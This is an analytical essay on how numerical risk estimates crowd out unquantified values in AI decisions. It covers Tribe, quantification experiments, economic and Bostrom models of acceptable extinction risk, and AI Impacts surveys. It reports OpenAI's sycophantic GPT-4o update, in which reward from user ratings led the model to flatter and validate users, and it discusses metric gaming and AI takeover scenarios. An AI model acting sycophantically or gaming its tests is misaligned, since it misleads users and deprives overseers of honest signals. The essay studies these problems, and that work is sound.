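The theorem applies to an optimiser that maximises a score. Forecasts and safety cases don't maximise anything, so the theorem doesn't apply when, for example, a charitable foundation funds research in response to a forecast of mass death from AI.

The problem arises when people are rewarded for a good result and can keep trying until they get one. A developer that retrains and retests a model until its safety case passes is selecting for whatever the case measures. A government that promised to bring the forecast chance of mass death below 1 per cent might find that permanent surveillance was the easiest way to do so. Economists have long studied the same problem among people, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes. In their models, an employer who rewards measurable results can lead workers away from what the employer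 wants.

Unlike the robot's goal, a safety case usually sets a pass mark. Suppose the reviewer requires *a* to be at least 6. A developer who starts at *a* = 2 and *b* = 4 can use the idle units to reach the pass mark, then stop, leaving *b* at 4. The safety case gives the developer no reason to go on to *a* = 10.

But the developer also wants revenue and an early release, and no amount of either is clearly enough. Once *a* has reached 6, the developer may move the other 4 units out of *b* and into growth, and the case will still pass. So a safety case with a narrow top claim doesn't necessarily cause the damage to an omitted value, but it won't prevent it, and a reviewer who reads a pass as general approval may stop looking for it.

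### How numbers crowd out other evidence

People can neglect unmeasured values even when nobody rewards them for it. The American legal scholar Laurence Tribe described how this happens in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), which attacked the use of probability calculations in court. Tribe was replying to the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley, who had proposed that jurors use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

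In their hypothetical case, the police find a palm print like the defendant's on a knife that someone used to kill his girlfriend. One person in a thousand has such a print. A juror who had put the chance that he did it at 25 per cent should, by their calculation, raise it to 99.7 per cent. Tribe pointed out that they had left out two possibilities that are hard to put a number on. The killer might have worn gloves or wiped the knife, and someone might have framed the defendant. With those included, the formula is approximately:

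P(he did it, given the print) = (1 − *g*)*p* ÷ [(1 − *g*)*p* + (*f* + *F*)(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the juror's starting probability, *f* is how common the print is, *g* is the chance that the killer would leave no matching print, and *F* is the chance of a frame-up. Finkelstein and Fairley had in effect set *g* and *F* to zero. If both are 10 per cent, the answer falls from 99.7 to 75 per cent. Nearly all of the drop comes from *F*, since raising only *g* to 10 per cent would leave the answer at 99.7 per cent.

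In another of Tribe's examples, the omission could change the verdict in a civil trial, where a claim must be more likely true than not. If one person in ten has the print, including a 25 per cent chance of a frame-up lowers the probability from 77 to 47 per cent. Tribe had no evidence for these values of *F*, and neither would a jury. He argued that two experts had overlooked an obvious possibility, probably because it was awkward to fit into their formula. He concluded that quantifying some important factors and leaving the softer ones vague could produce more mistakes than quantifying none.

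The number can also change which question people ask. Even a sound 99.7 per cent would be the probability that the defendant killed her, and murder also requires intent. Tribe expected jurors' attention to shift from the defendant's intent to his act, because only the act had a figure attached. A safety reviewer with a precise estimate of deaths from a medical AI system could make the same mistake and never ask whether patients agreed to its use.

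Tribe objected only to formal calculation at trial. He agreed with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa that mathematics was useful for showing where the distortion came from and how large it was. He also allowed that a professional body with enough skill and time might resist the temptation, though he thought a jury could not. A safety board is closer to such a body, but Finkelstein and Fairley were also professionals, so professional skill may not be enough.

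Tribe extended the argument to public policy in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, an essay on environmental law named after Los Angeles County's decision to plant more than 900 artificial trees and shrubs along a boulevard. The essay puts much of the blame on who commissions an analysis. An analyst working for one side of a dispute is under pressure to reduce everything to a common measure and leave out "soft" information that doesn't fit. The analysis then reflects the values of clients who can pay, and tends to exclude harms spread thinly over many people and the interests of future generations. But Tribe conceded that the techniques themselves don't require this. An analyst can describe an intangible value in words and work out what respecting it would cost.

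### What the experiments found

Tribe had an argument and some telling examples, but no measurements of how people decide. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments that measured this, with more than 23,000 participants. In each experiment, people chose between options that involved a trade-off, and the researchers randomly varied which side of the trade-off appeared as a number and which appeared in words, symbols or a bar chart.

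In the most informative experiment, 2,000 people imagined choosing which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance in the company and the other more likely to stay. The researchers told everyone what the probability phrases meant, for example that "almost certain" stood for 95 per cent.

| What appeared as a number | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both likelihoods | 27.9 per cent |
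| Neither | 32.7 per cent |
| Only the likelihood of advancing | 44.2 per cent |
| Only the likelihood of staying | 21.8 per cent |

The difference between the top two rows was not statistically significant. People chose much the same way whether everything was in numbers or everything was in words, but their choices shifted when only one side had a number. This supports Tribe's suspicion of partial quantification more than it supports a general suspicion of numbers.

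Chang and colleagues found the same pattern when real money was at stake. In a representative American sample of 602 people, 56 per cent gave a dollar to the charity with the better financial score when that score was shown as a number, compared with 26 per cent when the culture and community score was shown as a number instead. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, while skill with numbers made no clear difference. Technical review boards may therefore be more susceptible too, since their members are likely to feel comfortable with numbers.

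People tend to favour the option that does better on whatever is given as a number, probably because numbers are easy to compare. This tendency disappeared in a choice between two park projects when the researchers replaced scores such as 75/100 with awkward equivalents such as 51/68.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about safety reviews. Most participants made a quick decision about hotels, job candidates or charities, and none was reviewing an AI system. Every participant also saw both sides of the trade-off, so the experiments show that people underweight a value stated in words, but they don't show what happens when an analyst leaves it out. According to Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers*, the researchers advise presenters who can't quantify something to stress how large it is. This might offset the underweighting, but presenters could also use it to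 exaggerate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a release in which it put measurements ahead of a judgement. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

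OpenAI published two explanations within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail on the training and the decision to launch.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in the reinforcement learning of its chat models, and one update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

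This resembles the robot with an incomplete goal, where users' approval is *a* and honest advice is *b*. The match is imperfect because the theorem covers only a goal that omits one of these completely. OpenAI seems to have shifted the balance between two things it was already rewarding, and the old signal still gave honesty some weight.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including most of those for behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares their responses with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it.

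OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

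The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The company then promised to treat behaviour, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try models early, and add tests for sycophancy.

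The most visible changes since then have been in measurement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them. That October it said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI's promise to block launches over qualitative signals is harder for outsiders to check, because they wouldn't know if it had quietly blocked one.

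### How far to trust an unmeasured judgement

The GPT-4o case is persuasive partly because everyone knows how it ended. A rule that lets a feeling stop a launch could justify almost any decision. A manager could use it to hold back a rival team's model, or to approve a failing one because it "felt" safe. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, and without that number nobody can tell how reliable their unease was as a warning.

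Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates are harmful, and that testers feel uneasy about 4 of those and about 19 of the other 95. A company that blocked every update its testers felt uneasy about would stop 4 harmful ones and delay 19 good ones. This would be worthwhile only if delaying a good update did less than about a fifth as much harm as releasing a harmful one. A week's delay might well meet that condition for an update to a chatbot's personality, but it might not for an update to a model that helps doctors diagnose sepsis.

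A company could respond to testers' unease by requiring them to write down what bothers them and pausing long enough to investigate, without treating the unease as an automatic veto. In April 2025, somebody might have turned "slightly off" into "it agrees with me when I'm wrong", which is easy to test by asking the model to assess a bad business plan. The reasons would also be on record, so a reviewer could see whether a manager accepted such concerns only when they were convenient.

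The other objection to drawing a general lesson from the sycophancy case is that OpenAI's mistake was to measure too little, and that the remedy is more measurement. Part of OpenAI's own fix was a test for sycophancy. On this view, most unquantified values could be quantified, but nobody has done it yet. The promotion experiment gives the objection some support, because people's choices were no more distorted when both sides were described in numbers than when both were described in words.

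Better measurement helps when the missing value is something like sycophancy, which people can recognise and count in transcripts. But the theorem limits how much it helps, because it holds for any incomplete list of attributes. A model under pressure to score well on a sycophancy test could learn to disagree with people at random, which would make it less flattering but no more honest. Some replacement measures also have the same fault as the ones they replace. In its first account, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but a person who enjoys flattery may stay satisfied with it for years.

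## Folding values into a quality-of-life number

An analyst can sometimes include a value by folding it into a number already in the analysis. Health economists do this with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. They multiply each year of life by a quality weight, which is 1 for a year in full health and lower for a year of illness, so ten years at a weight of 0.7 come to 7 QALYs. The weight can reflect more than health, so someone who thinks life is worse without self-rule or purpose can lower it for that reason too.

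A philosopher and several economists have used life-years or consumption to work out how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for advanced AI. Their answers range from no risk to any risk short of certain extinction, depending on their assumptions. None of them measured the value of self-rule. Whether this omission matters depends on assumptions that have little to do with self-rule, such as how long people would live or how quickly the benefit of extra wealth declines.

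### Bostrom's rule for launching

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He therefore compares a launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

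In his simplest case, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. But the launch also has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if:

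(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

1 − *x* > 0.029

*x* < 0.971

Launching is therefore the better choice as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 per cent. At a 90 per cent risk, each person would still have 140 expected years, more than three times what they have now.

The general form allows for a change in how good life is as well as how long it lasts. If the yearly risk of death stays constant at *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*. A person can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ QALYs without a launch and (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ with one, so launching is better if:

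*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40), and *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality weights for life before and after are *q*₀ and *q*₁. Both must be positive, so the rule cannot represent a life worse than death.

The risk in this rule is the risk of dying, not of losing control. Bostrom points out that, on the same assumptions, people could accept an even higher probability of a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with theirs, because it might not kill everyone. He thinks the limit could plausibly be as high as 100 per cent. The survivors' years would still count towards the total, and their loss of self-government could affect it only through *q*₁.

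### When life afterwards is worse

In his models of timing, Bostrom assumes that life after a launch is two or ten times as good as life now. The calculation below, which is not Bostrom's, uses his formula but assumes that life after a launch is only half as good as life now, because people have lost self-rule or purpose. It applies the nuisance-parameter test to see whether an analyst may leave out that loss.

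| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk if life is as good as now | Highest acceptable risk if life is half as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 60 years | 33 per cent | None |

If people would live another 1,400 years after a launch, the loss of self-rule changes the decision only if the risk of extinction is between 94 and 97 per cent, so an analyst who expects a 20 per cent risk can leave it out. Bostrom also considers a case in which medicine never stops ageing and people would live another 60 years. At half the quality, those years are worth 30 good ones, which is less than the 40 that people already have, so launching would be a mistake even if it were perfectly safe.

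A ratio of one half is a strong claim, because it means a person would give up half of a long life to get self-rule back. Researchers measure quality weights for illness by asking people about such trades. In a study Bostrom cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Their answers imply a weight of at least 0.92 for lives that many healthy people would rate much lower. If people felt the same way about self-rule, the ratio would be close to 1.

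In the 60-year case, though, launching can be the worse choice even if the ratio stays above one half. At a risk of 20 per cent, it is worse if life afterwards is less than 83 per cent as good as life now. To choose, an analyst would need a fairly precise idea of what self-rule is worth, which nobody has. In the 1,400-year case, at the same risk, launching is worse only if life afterwards is less than 4 per cent as good.

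### Waiting, impatience and better lives

People could also launch later, once researchers have made superintelligence safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a steady rate *r*, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The best time to launch is:

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these waits:

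| Fall in risk each year, as a share of what remains | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent | None |
| 5 per cent | 8.8 years |
| 10 per cent | 9.4 years |
| 50 per cent | 3.9 years |
| 90 per cent | 1.7 years |

Bostrom finds that long waits make sense only if the starting risk is very high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If safety improves by 2 per cent a year, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50 to 51 per cent, but about one person in 40 dies in the meantime. If it improves by 90 per cent a year, most of the gain comes early, so a long wait adds little.

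He then adds discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts for about 33 years, and one of 40 years counts for about 18. This cuts the value of the longer life from 35 times that of the life people already expect to less than twice as much, which justifies waiting longer for safety. In the example where risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

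The reassuring result about self-rule also fails when future years are discounted. In the choice between launching now and never, a 3 per cent discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 97 to 44 per cent. If losing self-rule makes life afterwards half as good, the 1,400 years after a launch count for only 16, fewer than the discounted 18 that people have without one, so a launch is unacceptable at any level of risk. An analyst could treat the same loss of self-rule as negligible or decisive depending on how impatient she assumes people to be.

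A higher quality of life favours an earlier launch, but only up to a point. Bostrom derives the highest risk at which launching at once is better than waiting. With ρ for the discount rate, his result is equivalent to:

*p** = [(*m*₀ + ρ) ÷ (*m*₀ + ρ + *r*)] × (1 − *A*/*C*)

*A* is the discounted value of life if nobody ever launches, *q*₀/(*m*₀ + ρ), and *C* is the discounted value of life after a successful launch, *q*₁/(*m*₁ + ρ). The next table assumes a discount rate of 3 per cent and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year.

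| Quality of life afterwards, compared with now | Highest risk at which to launch at once |
|---|---|
| Half as good | Never launch |
| The same | 15 per cent |
| 2 times as good | 25 per cent |
| 10 times as good | 32 per cent |
| 1,000 times as good | 34 per cent |

As *q*₁ grows, *A*/*C* shrinks towards zero and *p** approaches the bracketed term, which is 34 per cent here. Once the future is good enough, the years before the launch hardly affect the result, which depends mainly on the chance of reaching that future. Waiting raises that chance by allowing more safety research and lowers it because some people die of ordinary causes first. Both effects are the same whether the future is 10 or 1,000 times better than the present.

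This saturation reduces the harm from overestimating gains in quality of life, but not the harm from overlooking losses. Changing the estimate from 10 times as good to 1,000 times as good raises the limit by two percentage points, while changing it from equally good to half as good turns a possible launch into one that should never happen. An analyst who is unsure about quality should therefore spend more effort estimating what people might lose than what they might gain.

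Bostrom also allows for diminishing returns from extra years of life, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. This makes the best choice more cautious but doesn't change the general picture. In his more detailed model, safety research speeds up once people have a complete system to study, and the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

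Some unquantified values appear in his paper. He treats fairness as extra weight for the interests of the worst off, which favours an earlier launch because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, and some involve democratic control, such as a state becoming more totalitarian to enforce the pause. He gives no matching list of the control people might lose if a launch succeeded, so his discussion treats democratic control only as a reason against waiting.

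### What people want besides good years

In the long online discussion that followed the paper, one critic objected that QALYs miss much of what ordinary people want, including happy lives for their children, a world that does not end and a world they can understand. The critic also pointed out that in the surgery comparison, a planner decides whether and when to operate without asking the patient.

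Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this way of counting is correct, or that it is his overall view. He thinks it could be one component of a more plausible ethics, or one faction in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly whose delegates represent rival ethical theories. He argued that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to isolate one element and work out what follows from it.

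He also pointed out that the paper does discuss people's concern for their families. An old woman might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, while they might want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom expects the two to roughly cancel out. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis.

Isolating one element is reasonable if somebody can add the others back later. An analyst can, at least in principle, easily add the wish to live in an understandable world by lowering *q*₁. The wish for humanity to continue is harder to add. People alive today hold it, so it belongs in a count of their interests even if that count excludes future generations. But a quality weight applies only to the years people live, and this wish concerns what happens if nobody is left, so it needs a separate term for the loss from extinction.

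The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a similar complaint about preferences, and adds that nobody has agreed to the gamble. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, but he doesn't ask for unanimous consent, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom does not discuss consent, and Häggström takes this as a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset".

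The limits of a quality weight are clearer for consent than for self-rule. If a company launched superintelligence in secret and everyone went on to live 1,400 wonderful years, *q*₁ would rightly be high, even though the company had wronged people by deciding without their consent. An analyst could subtract something for that wrong, but Häggström wants consent to be a condition that the decision must meet before anyone adds up the benefits.

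Häggström also guesses, without a survey to support him, that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and that they would not accept even 1 per cent. He anticipates the reply that people misunderstand their own interests and would accept the gamble if they thought about it properly. He regards that reply as paternalistic. He doesn't always oppose paternalism, but he does when it means accepting a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies.

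Häggström's harshest charge is that Bostrom is setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under criticism. Here the bold claim is that people should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. Bostrom does state the assumptions early and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But his abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The experiments by Chang and colleagues give some reason to share Häggström's worry. People tend to give less weight to what they read in words when a number stands beside it, so readers may discount Bostrom's written reservations when they see the 97 per cent figure.

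### Consumption in place of life-years

Economists have asked the same question with consumption, the goods and services that people use, as the main benefit of AI. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that later appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year. Each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction, a figure that he says he made up to illustrate the trade-off. Society chooses how many years to use it. The utility of a year of life is:

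*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or *ū* + log *c* if γ = 1

Here *c* is consumption, with today's American average set at 1. The number γ is the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant *ū* makes life better than that. Jones chooses *ū* so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, because economists value a year of American life at about $250,000 and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year.

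As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption. The best time to stop is when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, where 10 is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

| γ | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4 per cent |
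| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2 per cent |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the stopping point falls to 5. Life is already worth more than that, so the best choice is not to use the AI at all, for all three values of γ.

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year only one-sixth better. Jones finds that large risks can still be acceptable if AI also helps people live longer, because the benefit then comes "in the same units" as the risk. This largely explains why Bostrom, who counts years of life, accepts far higher risks than most of the results in the table support.

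Jones's utility function contains only consumption and a constant, *ū*, which covers everything else that makes life worth living, such as friendship or self-rule. This constant stays the same whatever the AI does. Jones does not test what would happen if it fell, but his figures can be used to work this out. Suppose using the AI made every later year 2 per cent less good, because people had less say over their lives. With γ = 1, the AI would still be worth using unless the loss reached about 10 per cent. With γ = 2, a loss of about 1.4 per cent is enough to make the AI not worth using, so the 2 per cent loss would change the best choice from 4.5 years of use to none.

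A cautious planner takes a small risk for a small gain, which a small omitted loss can cancel. This explains the second result, which may seem odd because γ = 2 is the more cautious assumption.

### Counting an AI takeover as a benefit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion. The title refers to a common nickname for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. They ask what one-off risk of extinction a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for economic growth of 30 per cent a year, compared with 1.75 per cent if AI never takes over. They add up utility over time, discounted at 3 per cent a year:

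*W* = ∫ e^(−ρ*t*) × *u*(*C*(*t*)) d*t*, where *u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−γ) − 1) ÷ (1 − γ)

highest acceptable risk = 1 − *W*(no takeover) ÷ *W*(successful takeover)

| γ | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | 45 per cent |
| 1.5 | 0.28 per cent |
| 2 | 0.001 per cent |

Growiec and Prettner regard γ = 1.5 as realistic, but they caution that nobody knows whether γ, a measure of how individuals feel about consumption, can be applied to the survival of humanity. In their model, the acceptable risk falls by a factor of about 40,000 as γ rises from 1 to 2, compared with a factor of about eight in Jones's model. The two models were built to answer different questions, but that does not explain the whole gap.

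The acceptable risk depends heavily on the level of consumption at which life becomes no better than death. In Growiec and Prettner's utility function, that level is *C* = 1, and their results fit a starting *C* of about 47,000. With γ = 1.5, a year of life would then be worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's calibration. People would already be so close to the function's upper limit that growth could hardly improve their lives. Using Jones's six times in the same calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. This more than fiftyfold difference comes from a value judgement about how good an ordinary life is now, compared with no life.

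The model also counts no loss from people giving up self-rule. Growiec and Prettner argue that growth can explode only if AI takes over the most important decisions, because human judgement would slow everything down. After that, people can no longer interfere. If the AI shares human goals and can correct its mistakes, they call the outcome "cornucopia" and treat it as always better than no takeover, since it brings faster growth with no added downside. But with γ = 1.5, a successful takeover improves total welfare by only about 0.28 per cent. If losing control made people's lives worse by even 0.3 per cent, the planner should refuse a takeover that was certain to go well.

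Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that people could suffer a loss of agency, purpose and social ties as a side effect of growth under AI, but in their equations this loss matters only because it makes extinction more likely. A population that felt useless for centuries but survived would lose no utility in their model. Their general formula also includes a parameter for inequality, but they set it aside in the numerical results.

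Their definition of doom includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but when they calculate the acceptable risk, they assume that everyone dies, so doom has a utility of zero. Their calculation would give that same zero to a future in which people lived for 1,400 years under a misaligned AI. Bostrom's rule would treat that future as a complete success unless someone lowered *q*₁.

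## Asking forecasters how good the outcome would be

An analyst using a model of life-years or consumption has to choose how good life would be after advanced AI arrives to get an answer. Survey designers can leave that choice to respondents. If a question about the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome doesn't define the phrase, each respondent judges both what is likely to happen and how bad it would be, then gives one percentage that combines the two.

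### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers a question of this kind since 2016. Respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100 per cent probability among five labels for how good or bad its long-run impact on humanity would be. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which describes a related survey from 2019, reprints the labels in full. Only the two extreme labels include an example, "rapid growth in human flourishing" for extremely good and "human extinction" for extremely bad. Respondents decide for themselves how self-rule, fairness and meaning count towards their answer.

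In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the results for the 2,704 who answered this question:

| Long-run impact | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10 per cent | 23 per cent |
| On balance good | 25 per cent | 29 per cent |
| More or less neutral | 20 per cent | 21 per cent |
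| On balance bad | 15 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Extremely bad | 5 per cent | 9 per cent |

The medians don't add up to 100 because each label's median is calculated separately. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the medians in the 2016 survey were 20 per cent for an extremely good outcome and 5 per cent for an extremely bad one. The typical respondent in 2023 was therefore less hopeful about the best outcomes but no more worried about the worst.

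In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability to an extremely good outcome and some to an extremely bad one. Nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad still put the chance of an extremely bad one at 5 per cent or more. A survey that asks only which outcome people expect loses this information. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers what impact they expected, and 9.7 per cent said an extremely negative one. That is the share of respondents who expected such an impact, whereas the similar figure of 9 per cent in the table is the mean probability that AI Impacts respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome.

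AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

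The most quoted result comes from a different question, about the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 they were 5 and 16.2 per cent. It also reports how the audience of an event at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the question. These people had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so they were not typical. Their median answer before the event began was between 40 and 60 per cent.

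The 2024 respondents also rated how much scenarios for the next 30 years concerned them. Portfolio reports that 77 per cent found large-scale manipulation of public opinion a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. "Concern" mixes likelihood with severity, so respondents may have meant only that manipulation was nearer. But a harm threshold based on deaths and dollars would leave out manipulation, the scenario that worried more of them.

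### Same events, different answers

Two respondents can expect exactly the same future and still fill in the AI Impacts question differently. Suppose Anna and Ben agree on these probabilities:

| What happens | Probability | Anna's label | Ben's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 5 per cent | Extremely bad | Extremely bad |
| People live long, comfortable lives but AI systems make all important decisions | 30 per cent | Extremely bad | On balance good |
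| People live long, comfortable lives and govern themselves | 65 per cent | Extremely good | Extremely good |

Anna reports a 35 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome and Ben reports 5 per cent. Someone who saw only these figures would think Anna knew of a danger Ben had missed. A third respondent, Carla, might also report 35 per cent because she thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that everyone will die. Anna and Carla would seem to agree, although Carla might want money spent on preventing pandemics and Anna might want it spent on keeping elected governments in charge.

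The researchers could separate the two judgements by describing each future in a paragraph, then asking forecasters first how likely it is and then how good it would be. Their list would leave out some futures, but a reader could at least see where Anna and Ben disagreed.

The 2023 results suggest that this may matter. If every respondent thought extinction and severe disempowerment were both extremely bad, the "extremely bad" label should receive at least as much probability as the two events together. But the mean was 9 per cent for the label and 16.2 per cent for the events. Perhaps some respondents don't regard disempowerment as extremely bad. A reader commenting on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, an online discussion of the results, suggested that some might even think it good, but then realised that the answers being discussed there covered different periods, which explained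 part of the gap between them. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap between 9 and 16.2 per cent, and only about half of the respondents saw the version about events.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods treats the two kinds of question as checks on each other, since both had a median of about 5 per cent. They are good checks on whether researchers take very bad outcomes seriously, but weaker evidence of what researchers expect to happen, because one is about events and the other calls for an evaluation.

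Combining the five labels into one score adds a further judgement. The questionnaire in *Forecasting AI Progress* has a code beside each label, from 2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad. With the mean probabilities from 2023, the average would be:

(0.23 × 2) + (0.29 × 1) + (0.21 × 0) − (0.18 × 1) − (0.09 × 2) = 0.39

The result is mildly positive only because extinction is coded as exactly as bad as rapid flourishing is good. If extinction were coded as −7 and the other codes stayed the same, the average would be slightly below zero. The respondents' answers can't be used to determine which code is right.

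Researchers can instead define the severe outcome themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks and gave examples of a catastrophe, such as more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes within five years. The five risks they expected to do the most severe harm included power centralisation and false information, whose harm is hard to count in deaths. The experts also rated their overall concern about each risk, so they could express worries that the examples did not cover.

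### What counts as an existential catastrophe

A forecast of "existential catastrophe" sounds more factual than a forecast of an "extremely bad" outcome because "existential" suggests that everyone dies, but the usual definitions are broader. In 2013 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its "potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Applying either definition requires a view about which futures are worth having.

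Bostrom and Ord both count some futures in which people survive as existential catastrophes. Bostrom's categories include "flawed realisation", where humanity develops all the technology it could want but uses it to build something dismal and irreversible. Ord discusses permanent dystopias that the people in them want. In one of his examples, people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable such machines are. A forecaster who thought that intelligence mattered more than feeling could rate the same future as very good.

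Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at about 1 in 10. Someone who shared all his beliefs about what AI will do, but disagreed with him about what makes a future valuable, might say 1 in 5 or 1 in 30.

AI Impacts' other question comes closer to naming events, since it covers extinction and disempowerment and does not mention potential. But because of the word "similarly", respondents still have to decide which losses of power are as severe as extinction. A respondent who thinks none are will give an answer about extinction alone.

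### Losing influence without losing lives

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a future that Anna and Ben would disagree about. Companies, voters and officials hand over one task after another to AI because it does each of them better or more cheaply. This happens without any AI system seizing power or any sudden jump in capability.

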